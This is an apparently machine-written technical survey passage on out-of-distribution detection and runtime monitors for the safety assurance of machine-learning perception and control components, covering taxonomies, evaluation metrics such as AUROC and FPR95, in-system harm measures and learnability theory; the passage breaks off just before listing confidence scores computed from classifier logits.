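# Out-of-distribution detection for the safety assurance of machine-learning components

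## Unfamiliar inputs, operating domains and the kinds of detector

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs beside or inside a machine-learning component and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the component's training data. Engineers add one because an ordinary trained network has no built-in way to reject an input. A network trained only to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a picture of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", and may do so with high confidence. Such an error is more serious in a car's pedestrian detector or an aircraft's landing aid, where the output goes directly to the systems that steer or brake.

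Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but the problem in this form is recent. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. Hundreds of papers have followed, many of them about image classifiers. Safety engineers have their own need for such detection because they must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The owners of the safety case must get it approved before deployment and keep it valid for as long as the system runs.

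### Why the closed world fails

Most machine learning relies on the closed-world assumption that each input a model receives after training is drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. If a model that reads road signs gets 99% of held-out images right, and the images on the road come from the same distribution, it will get about 99% of those right too. Without the assumption, the test score is little evidence of how accurate the model will be on the road.

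Ordinary conditions on roads and in hospital wards and warehouses break the closed-world assumption. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers, list blurred camera images, unexpectedly thick fog, cars moved from American to British roads, and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Some of the most important scenes are also too dangerous or too expensive to collect as data. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, hold that safety-critical systems can no longer rely on the assumption at all. That seems right for anything that works outdoors. A fenced-off robot arm on a single production line comes closer to meeting the assumption, though its inputs can still change, for example when a lamp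 fails.

### Three regions that overlap

An input may be unfamiliar because it falls outside the operational design domain (ODD) or outside the training distribution. The ODD is the set of conditions in which the designers specify that the system works, such as weather, place, speed and time of day. The idea comes from the car industry, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, has adapted it to machine-learning components. The training distribution is the statistical source of the data from which the model learned. Inputs from this distribution are called in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not the model gets them right.

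*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) adds the model scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the true one, the scope is D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}. The scope is specific to each model, so retraining the network changes it even when the ODD and the training data stay the same. It can't be observed directly, because determining it would require the true answer for every possible input.

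Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference between these cases with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, and nobody claimed that the car would read it. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but the data cover it too thinly for the model to learn it. The model can also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score even though those settings made performance on that sign worse. The passenger sees the same misreading each time, but the remedy is to keep the car in Europe in the first case, to collect more images in the second and to retrain the model in the third.

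The review counts both the rare sign and the unlearned sign as OOD with respect to the model, which stretches the term. The unlearned sign was in the training data, so by the usual definition it is in-distribution but outside the model scope. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish the two cases and call the unlearned sign's case an in-distribution error. The distinction matters greatly for detectors, because one that measures only unfamiliarity will accept a familiar sign no matter how badly the model misreads it.

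The regions can also differ in the opposite direction. Models often handle some OOD inputs correctly, and an alarm on those inputs interrupts service without improving safety. Training data can also lie outside the ODD. In the runway dataset that Dario and colleagues used, only about 64% of the training images fell inside the ODD they had defined. They nonetheless draw the training distribution and the model scope wholly inside the ODD in their diagram, reasoning that the data ought to represent the ODD and that nothing from outside it should reach the model. This is a sensible design rule, but whether a given dataset follows it needs checking.

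A more basic difficulty is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At 80.4% the classifier is clearly worse but still mostly right, so it is hard to say whether those images are OOD. New classes are easier to judge, because a dinosaur is OOD for any classifier with no dinosaur class. For other kinds of change, somebody has to choose the boundary. Guérin and colleagues even say that only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution.

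*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the reference has practically none. By this definition, pictures of cars are clearly OOD relative to pictures of animals. Cars also often drive in conditions whose distributions half overlap, such as daylight and dusk on the same road, and the definition does not settle these cases.

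### What shifts, and how far

A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between inputs and labels. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, where X is the input and Y is the label. A common example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when pedestrians look different but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

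A semantic shift changes what inputs contain or mean. *COOkeD* (2025) gives the condition as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P′ is the distribution at run time, and adds that classes absent from training must appear. This second requirement is needed because P(Y) can change without anything unfamiliar appearing, for example if a motorway carries more lorries than the training routes did. Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which P(X) stays the same but P(Y | X) changes because a label has acquired a new definition, as would happen if a road authority gave an old sign a new meaning. A detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect this, because the inputs have not changed.

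*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift, such as a bicycle unknown to the system, and covariate shift, such as night driving, as independent axes. They are not fully independent, because new content also changes the pixels. A shift in P(Y) therefore also shifts P(X), as Yang and Zhou's survey notes.

The shifts a detector should flag depend on the application. Most research addresses semantic shift, and Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should refuse any input that departs from its training data. Cars and aircraft seem to belong with these exceptions, at least where accuracy falls sharply at night or in fog. The standard benchmarks do not reward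 a detector for flagging fog, so a benchmark score presented as safety evidence does not show that the detector can do so.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near-OOD and far-OOD by how closely they resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put other small photographs of objects in the near group, and handwritten digits and textures in the far group. The definitions vary. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the same benchmark, defined near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues' later version sorts by content for small datasets, but for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 varied classes, it sorts by how well existing detectors perform. Under that last criterion, "near" means hard for current methods to detect, so a better detector would change which data counts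 as near.

Yang, Yu and Desell describe an even harder case, which they call adjacent OOD. They take one dataset, treat a random selection of its labels as in-distribution and treat the rest as OOD. The cameras, backgrounds and framing are then much the same on both sides, and only the label is new. They also prove that such overlap can never be ruled out for a real-world system. An example would be a new sign on a familiar kind of pole, in familiar light.

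### From input to fallback

Every kind of detector turns an input into a number, the score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, a score of λ or more means OOD and a lower score means ID, although some methods reverse the scale. Suppose the score is the difference between a camera frame's average brightness and the average over the training set. An ordinary daytime frame scores low, a frame from a dark tunnel scores high, and someone has to choose the threshold between them. A low threshold causes false alarms under every bridge, and a high one causes missed detections at dusk. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

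An alarm makes the system safer only through the fallback, the action the system takes in response, such as slowing down, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler controller. Hodge and colleagues point out that a blurred sign may need different treatment from a sign that nobody has seen before, so an alarm that doesn't distinguish between them may provide too little information to choose a good response.

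The kind of detector needed also depends on how quickly the inputs change. The lights in a warehouse can fail between one frame and the next, and a detector that scores single inputs can catch this. The plants around a farm robot grow over weeks, so no single frame looks odd. Detecting this change requires comparing whole batches of recent inputs with the training set. Braking would not help, so the sensible response is to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

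### Where it sits, what trained it, what it computes

The literature sorts detectors under headings that answer three separate questions, often without saying which.

Hodge and colleagues divide detectors mainly by where they sit relative to the monitored model. A filter is part of the model and uses its outputs or features; in their notation, M_OOD ⊂ M. It is efficient because only one algorithm has to run, but its performance depends on the network whose failures it should catch. A wrapper, written M_OOD(M), is a second algorithm around the model. It takes extra computation but can give its own judgement. The independence of that judgement varies widely, since some wrappers take the monitored model's features as input.

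Detectors also differ in their training data. The review defines a supervised detector as one that learns from examples labelled ID or OOD. It tends to do best where those labels are good, but someone has to supply the OOD examples in advance, and later OOD inputs may resemble none of them. A semi-supervised detector learns from a few labels or from examples of one kind only, usually ID data, and draws a boundary around them. An unsupervised detector learns from unlabelled data. The review puts reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, in a separate category.

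Training without labels saves money, but Yang, Yu and Desell show that it can leave a detector unable to recognise new labels. Suppose an image has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. A network trains on a substitute task that needs only x₁, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph, while the labels that separate ID from OOD depend only on x₂. If training removes all information the task does not need, the network's internal representation z holds no information about x₂ (I(x₂; z) = 0), and no detector built on z can tell a known label from a new one. They call this label blindness. In their illustration, the labels are facial expressions, and the network responds only weakly to eyebrows and mouths. The proof assumes that training removes all the unneeded information and that x₁ and x₂ are fully independent, which is an extreme case. For milder cases, they give a lower bound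 on the error and report experiments in which existing label-free detectors fail.

Training on class labels can also leave a classifier without the features needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had not learned what separates cats from dogs, because it did not need to know this to tell cats from trucks. A detector that measured distances between the classifier's features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance.

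What the detector computes is a further question, and most method names refer to it:

- Rule-based detectors check inputs or outputs against constraints that engineers have written down.
- Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's embedding, the vector by which a network represents it, lies from the embeddings of the training data.
- Density-based detectors estimate how probable the input is under a statistical model of the training data.
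- Reconstruction-based detectors compress the input and rebuild it, usually with a network called an autoencoder, and use the rebuilding error as the score. The hope is that the network rebuilds unfamiliar things badly.
- Confidence-based detectors use the probabilities that the classifier itself puts out.
- Foundation-model detectors borrow embeddings from a large pre-trained model such as CLIP, which learned from images and text together.

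The foundation-model entry describes where a detector gets its embeddings more than what it computes from them, since such a detector may then measure a distance. Yang and Zhou's survey uses only four groups (classification, density, distance and reconstruction), none of which covers hand-written rules.

The answers to these questions can be combined freely. A distance can come from the monitored model's own features or from CLIP, and a density model can use raw images or a classifier's features. This causes trouble only when the questions are not kept separate, as in the review by Hodge and colleagues, which applies its own headings inconsistently. The clearest case is softmax confidence. The softmax is the last step of a classifier, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of them. The review lists MSP as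 a supervised filter, both for checking data and for checking the trained model, but later includes it among the supervised wrappers, in a comparison of scores that can be attached to a finished network. It also lists ODIN, a method that adjusts the softmax and slightly alters the input to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores, as a filter, but lists an extension of ODIN that needs only ID data as a semi-supervised wrapper. Dropping the OOD data justifies calling the extension semi-supervised, but not moving it from filters to wrappers.

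By the definition, MSP and both versions of ODIN are filters, because they cannot be computed without the monitored model. Distance on a classifier's features is a borderline case, because it fits a second statistical model to the features of the first. An engineer who wants an independent check therefore has to look at what the detector takes as input, since a detector called a "wrapper" may still depend on the monitored model. The word "supervised" is also ambiguous, because MSP needs the class labels used to train the classifier but no labels marking inputs as ID or OOD.

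### Sorting monitors by threat

Dario and colleagues begin with three things that can go wrong. An ODD violation is an input from conditions in which the system is not supposed to work. They use "OOD threat" narrowly, for an input inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. An in-distribution error is a familiar input that the model gets wrong, sometimes because an attacker has altered it imperceptibly. For a system designed for European roads, rough examples are a Chinese sign, a rare European sign and a familiar sign that the model failed to learn.

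Each threat has its own kind of monitor. An ODD monitor mostly applies rules to data such as position and speed, often from extra sensors, and engineers can verify and certify it. An OOD monitor uses only the model's inputs and associated metadata. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's middle layers or output for signs of error. ODD and OOD monitors don't need anything the model produces, so they can act before it runs.

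Under this scheme, a detector that reads the model's internals or outputs is not an OOD monitor. Much of the field's best-known work, including MSP, ODIN and distances on the model's features, is therefore classed as OMS monitoring. This is because a strange pattern inside the network may come from a strange input or from the model misreading an ordinary one, and it is not possible to tell which from the pattern alone.

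| Detector | Place and training, per Hodge and colleagues | What it computes | Monitor type, by Dario and colleagues' criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on a safe operating envelope | Filter, semi-supervised | Rules | ODD |
| Autoencoder on input images | Filter at one stage, wrapper at another; semi-supervised | Reconstruction error | OOD |
| CLIP embeddings of driving scenes | Wrapper, semi-supervised | Clusters of foundation-model embeddings | OOD |
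| Distance on a classifier's features | Wrapper, supervised | Distance | OMS |
| Trainable density model on a classifier's features | Filter, semi-supervised | Density | OMS |
| Maximum softmax probability | Filter, also among wrappers; supervised | Confidence | OMS |

Li and colleagues provide some independent support for the exclusion. A detector on a classifier's features measures whether the features are unusual, and a detector on its outputs measures how uncertain the classifier is among its known labels. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous but ordinary image and confident about an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues also find serious limits in density and generative models, so their paper is not a strong case for input-only monitors.

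The scheme's weakness is that signals and threats do not match one to one. In 2022 Guérin and colleagues, who want monitors judged by the errors they catch, insisted that OOD and OMS detection are evaluation settings and that the same methods serve both. Three of them also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which sorts methods by the signal they read. Dario and colleagues accept that an OMS monitor will catch some OOD inputs, yet a filter that caught all of them would still not count as an OOD monitor. The scheme works better as a rule about what an engineer can conclude from an alarm. An alarm is evidence about the input if the monitor reads only inputs, but an alarm from a monitor that reads the model is evidence of a problem without identifying its source.

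The classifications are useful for different purposes. Whether a detector is a filter or a wrapper affects how much computing power it needs and whether it can fail together with the model. Classifying detectors by training data shows what a developer has to collect and justify, and which unexpected inputs were never sampled. Classifying them by what they compute shows which assumptions an assessor will want to question, and a speed limit is much easier to question than a distance between embeddings. Classifying them by threat is the most useful for finding gaps. For example, a car could have several filters and a wrapper that all detect odd-looking signs, but nothing that detects when the car has left Europe.

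## What a safety argument needs from a detector, and how it is measured

An engineer who relies on a detector in a safety case needs six things from it: error rates tied to a hazard, independence from the monitored model's failures, a bounded response time, a guarantee with stated assumptions, an alarm that people can interpret, and validity after updates. Most research papers report only how well a detector's scores separate one dataset from another.

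### The six needs

Some missed detections can lead to far more harm than others. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a road-sign classifier. Reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20" is less severe than reading "stop" as "speed limit 30", but a detection rate averaged over all signs counts both errors equally. The safety case needs the rate of misses that lead to a named hazard, such as driving through a junction without stopping. It also needs the rate of false alarms that create a hazard, such as braking for no reason in fast traffic.

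Engineers would like to multiply the model's failure rate by the detector's to estimate how often both fail, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a model misreads 20% of unfamiliar signs and a detector fails to flag 10% of unfamiliar signs. If the failures are independent, both happen on 2% of unfamiliar signs. If the model misreads every sign that the detector misses, both happen on 10%. Filters are the most vulnerable to shared failures because a network that gives an unfamiliar sign the features of a familiar one can corrupt both the model's output and the detector's score.

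The detector's response time needs an upper limit. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels about 28 metres before a detector that needs two seconds of video can raise an alarm. The limit has to cover the worst case, because the delay can exceed the average when the processor is busy, and it has to leave enough time for the fallback to finish.

A test shows how a detector performed on the test data. Any wider claim rests on assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and an assessor can challenge those assumptions only if they are written down. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that under some conditions no method can learn the task, so some assumptions are unavoidable.

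Both the person who takes over after an alarm and the investigator who later reads the log need to know what the alarm means. Dario and colleagues note that rules about neuron values are opaque from a system-safety perspective. Two papers try to make monitors more readable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to a degree, to explain when a car's perception is unreliable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its estimate relies, and discarding the estimate if they are absent. The paper calls inputs that fail this check "out-of-model-scope", whereas Guérin and colleagues use that term for any input on which the output is wrong.

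Retraining the model can invalidate much of this evidence. Guérin and colleagues point out that retraining probably changes the model's scope, and with it the ideal monitor. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, reports that detectors' performance varied even between stages of a network's training. A wrapper that uses only the input doesn't change with the model, but its boundary becomes outdated when developers add new kinds of training data.

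### What the usual scores measure

In what follows, a positive is an input the detector should reject, so a true positive is a correct alarm and a false positive is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that do.

If stranger inputs get higher scores, lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input.

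The other common measure, FPR95, is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Some papers count ID inputs as the positives instead, so readers have to check the convention. In those papers, FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, and its value can be very different.

Two hypothetical detectors show how AUROC and FPR95 can obscure a difference that matters for safety. Detector A scores 95% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the other 5% below every ID input. Detector B scores every OOD input above 95% of the ID inputs and below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, and A has the better FPR95, at 0% compared with 5% for B. But B can catch every OOD input with a 5% false-alarm rate, while A will miss at least one in twenty unless it rejects every input. B is by far the better detector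 if the OOD inputs that A misses are the pedestrians in wheelchairs.

Computing FPR95 also requires OOD examples, because its threshold is the one that catches 95% of them. A developer who has none must set the threshold on ID data, without knowing what fraction of OOD inputs it will catch.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are. Fang and colleagues explain that researchers chose them because the share of OOD inputs in operation is unknown and could be almost anything. That is a good reason to use them when comparing detectors in the laboratory, but a system in service has some actual share of OOD inputs, and the value of an alarm depends on that share.

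### Rare events and long videos

If a camera runs at 10 frames a second, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 30 false alarms a minute. If one frame in 10,000 is OOD and the detector catches 95% of those, then in a million frames it catches 95 of the 100 OOD frames and wrongly rejects 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

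Whether a 0.2% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on the fallback. Frequent false alarms are acceptable if a drone only hovers for a moment after each one, but not if a car brakes each time. A driver who hears 30 alarms a minute will soon ignore them.

The miss rate is hard to measure for the opposite reason, which is that there are so few OOD events to test on. If a detector misses a fraction p of OOD events, its chance of catching all n independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 events with no misses, or about 470 with one miss. A claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 events with no misses.

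A car that spends 30 seconds in a fog bank records 300 video frames at ten frames per second, all with the same fog, the same lens and nearly the same light. A detector that accepts one of these frames will probably accept the next, so multiplying the per-frame probabilities gives the wrong probability that it accepts all 300. The whole fog bank counts as little more than one event.

A frame-level miss rate of 5% could mean that the detector misses one frame in twenty in every fog bank, which hardly matters if a single alarm slows the car, or that it misses every frame of one fog bank in twenty. False alarms also cluster, so 30 a minute may reach the driver as one three-second warning. Results from even 300 separate fog banks are evidence only about fog, not about how the detector will perform in snow.

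### Counting errors and harm

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that start from what happens to the system. For a model f, a monitor m and an input x, the safety return R_S adds up how safe the system is from that moment to the end of the run, and the mission return R_M adds up how well it does its job. Let f* be a model that always answers correctly and p(x) the likelihood of each input in the ODD. The integrals run over the whole ODD:

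- Safety gain: SG = ∫ p(x) [R_S(f, m; x) − R_S(f; x)] dx
- Residual hazard: RH = ∫ p(x) [R_S(f*; x) − R_S(f, m; x)] dx
- Availability cost: AC = ∫ p(x) [R_M(f; x) − R_M(f, m; x)] dx

The safety gain is the part of the unmonitored model's hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the part that remains. The availability cost is the useful work lost by adding the monitor. Nobody can compute these integrals for a real road, so engineers average the same differences over a labelled test set and then have to argue that the test set represents the operational design domain (ODD).

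For a classifier whose errors all count the same, the formulas reduce to shares of all inputs. SG is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects, RH is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and AC is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

Guerin and colleagues tried this on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, using test images with normal and altered brightness. One monitor checked for outliers among the classifier's own features, and the other among the features of a separate autoencoder. The autoencoder monitor had a higher safety gain than the classifier-feature monitor (0.184 versus 0.074) and a lower residual hazard (0.140 versus 0.251), but a higher availability cost (0.304 versus 0.154).

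Some division shows that the monitor behind the second set of figures did no better than rejecting images at random. The classifier was wrong on about 32% of the images. The monitor on the classifier's features caught 23% of these errors and rejected 23% of the correct answers, while the autoencoder monitor caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct answers. One crude monitor on one small network proves little about filters in general, but it shows why an engineer should not read a low availability cost on its own.

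A risk-coverage curve shows the same weakness. Coverage is the share of inputs the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Moving the threshold traces the curve. In terms of the three measures, coverage is 1 − SG − AC and risk is RH divided by coverage. The autoencoder monitor accepts 51% of the images and has a risk of 27%. The other monitor accepts 77% and has a risk of about 32%, the same as with no monitor.

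Henriksson uses the risk-coverage trade-off to connect a network's performance with functional safety requirements, so that safety engineers can set and check a requirement on a deep-learning component, such as a risk below 1% at a coverage of at least 90%. Guerin and colleagues object that coverage and risk cannot represent the harm a wrong rejection may do.

In a drone experiment, a network proposed zones for an emergency landing, and a monitor could veto each one. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged zone by zone, but a safety gain of only 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212 when judged by where the drone would finally land. Vetoing a good zone sometimes left no other safe option, so a false alarm could make the landing more dangerous.

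They found a similar gap in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars and an alarm makes the car stop at once. The monitor checked image contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame. Over 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise, the frame-by-frame results looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But about 15% of the simulations led to an accident without the monitor, and the monitor prevented only half of those. It also cut the car's running time by 80%. Each run lasted 220 frames, so an availability cost of 0.065 means about 14 needless alarms per run, and one alarm is enough to end the trip.

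The simulated car stopped instantly and never set off again, which exaggerates the loss. Even so, nobody could have predicted these results from the frame-level scores. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* also considers it important to evaluate a monitor inside its system, for example by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

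These measures can count either unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers as positives, and researchers disagree about which a monitor should reject. Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that it should reject wrong answers. In their view, OOD detection began as a stand-in for error detection, based on the belief that a network is reliable on inputs like its training data. They consider the stand-in unnecessary because anyone with a labelled dataset can score error detection directly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, takes the same view.

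Guérin and colleagues tested how good the stand-in is by simulating a perfect OOD detector from the known labels. They paired three ID datasets with nine OOD sets each and ran two network designs on all 27 pairs. The OOD sets contained new classes, changes such as blur, or adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations made to fool a network.

On new classes, every alarm from the perfect detector was correct, because a model cannot name a class it never learned. But the detector still missed errors on familiar images, and the median share of all errors it caught was below 93%. On altered images and attacks, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers. The comparison between six real monitors changed when they were scored on detecting errors instead of OOD inputs. For instance, Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects whatever falls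 outside. It was clearly the most cautious monitor when scored on errors, but not when scored on OOD inputs.

The experiment probably overstates how much a perfect detector would help, since its test sets contain far more OOD images than most systems would encounter. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and one input in 10,000 is OOD, a million inputs would produce about 50,000 errors on familiar inputs and at most 100 on OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector would therefore catch at most about 0.2% of the errors.

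A safety engineer can reply that a safety case must not rely on luck. Hodge and colleagues say that safety claims are made with respect to the defined ODD, and nobody can assume they hold outside it. If a car built for Europe happens to read a Chinese sign correctly, an alarm is still correct, because no test in the safety case showed that the car would read the sign correctly, and it may misread the next one.

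Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe the extreme version of this position, which treats everything not directly encountered in training as unknown. They call this definition very limiting but perhaps the most appealing for safety, because it allows strict guarantees about behaviour already known.

The 50,000 errors on familiar inputs also seem less serious for the safety argument. The developers measured that 5% error rate before deployment, so they can plan for it in the safety case, perhaps by adding a second sensor, but nobody has measured the error rate on the unfamiliar inputs.

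The reply is convincing for inputs outside the ODD. It is weaker for inputs inside the ODD that the training data missed, because the safety case claims to cover them and a car that rejects all of them may hardly move. For these inputs, the share of errors caught is the better test. But developers can only measure it on labelled data, so a high score is not evidence about conditions for which they have no such data. An engineer therefore needs to know both the residual hazard inside the ODD and the miss rate for inputs from outside it.

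### Alarms that come too late

Haider and colleagues tested how well OOD detection prevents actual harm. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. Then they changed the environment in five ways, ran 100 episodes of each, and counted the episodes in which the box fell from a height of more than 10 cm.

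One detector measured the distance from the current state to the nearest states seen in training. A second used a recurrent network to predict several steps ahead, and a third, called PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action. The last two used their prediction error as the score. Average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.90 for all three, so they performed almost equally by that measure.

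The researchers then set each threshold so that the detector accepted 99% of ID validation data, and tested whether the alarms came early enough. To find the last moment when an alarm could have helped, they replayed every episode in which the box fell and froze the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the fall no longer happened. That moment was on average 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change, and only alarms before it counted as detections. The table gives the results for PEDM, which did best of the three on this test.

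| Change to the environment | Episodes with a fall, out of 100 | Falls that freezing could prevent | AUROC | Detected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% |

On average, PEDM raised the alarm in time for 65% of the falls, the recurrent network for 55% and the nearest-neighbour detector for 52%. With the sphere, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.97 but was in time for only 58% of the falls. This detector checks single states, so it is almost bound to be late with a heavy box, which looks like any other until the arm tries to lift it. It was the best detector when the box lay near the table's edge, because an extreme position is visible at once.

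With the moving box, the fallback of freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 falls. If the other 41 count as missed detections, they explain much of the low rate.

False-alarm rates under this scheme averaged between 81% and 85%. The scheme is harsh because it counts a late alarm as a miss and apparently counts any alarm in a harmless episode as false. Still, with the box near the edge, the arm succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes, and an alarm in most of those would have interrupted a job that was going well. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive and not very specific, because it does not distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones.

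### When detection can be learned

A detector trained only on ID data needs an assumption about where the unfamiliar inputs will lie. Fang and colleagues worked out when such training can succeed, using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which studies what a learner can guarantee from finite data. They define a domain as a mixture of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. OOD detection is learnable for a set of domains and a class of models if some algorithm, given only ID examples, approaches the lowest error possible for that class as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every domain in the set.

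If the set includes every possible domain, OOD detection is not learnable for any class of models that contains more than one detector, because the in-distribution and OOD data can overlap. When a foggy frame could come from either distribution, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that.

Detection can also fail when the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap. A frame slightly darker than any in the training data may be a rare ID frame that the sample missed, or it may be OOD. The training data are consistent with both possibilities, so any fixed decision is wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected neural networks and for detectors that put a threshold on such a network's softmax confidence, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is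 finite, a large enough network suffices. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this result to be reassuring in practice.

Under the narrower assumptions that there are finitely many candidate ID distributions and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution, a single model can be close to optimal both at handling ID inputs and at rejecting every OOD distribution that might accompany that ID distribution.

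Detection is also learnable under suitable conditions if all OOD inputs lie more than some distance τ from all ID inputs, which is a formal version of far-OOD. A nearest-neighbour detector then works. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID inputs, so detecting them may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to common evaluation measures and again proves impossibility theorems for some cases.

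Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, where they distinguish two guarantees. Under uniform learnability, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but there is no fixed limit on how many examples it may need.

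They proved that the absence of overlap is not enough even for the non-uniform guarantee, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. However, a gap of τ makes the non-uniform guarantee possible, and also the uniform one if the ID region has a known maximum size. Sufficiently smooth probability densities can replace the gap, as long as the distributions still do not overlap.

The difference between the guarantees determines whether a development team can budget for data collection. The gap is harder to justify, because it concerns inputs that nobody has collected, and no amount of ID data can confirm it. Yang, Yu and Desell argue that nobody can rule out overlap in a real-world system, which counts against assuming a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between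 ID and OOD images. Adjacent OOD inputs, such as a new sign in an otherwise familiar scene, may well lack that separation.

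## Filters that read the monitored model's own outputs

The detector that adds the least computation to a classifier uses numbers the classifier already produces. Its simplest forms need no extra training and barely increase response time.

### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier with K classes puts out K numbers called logits, z₁ to z_K, one for each class. A logit can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

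p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Three common scores come straight from these numbers:

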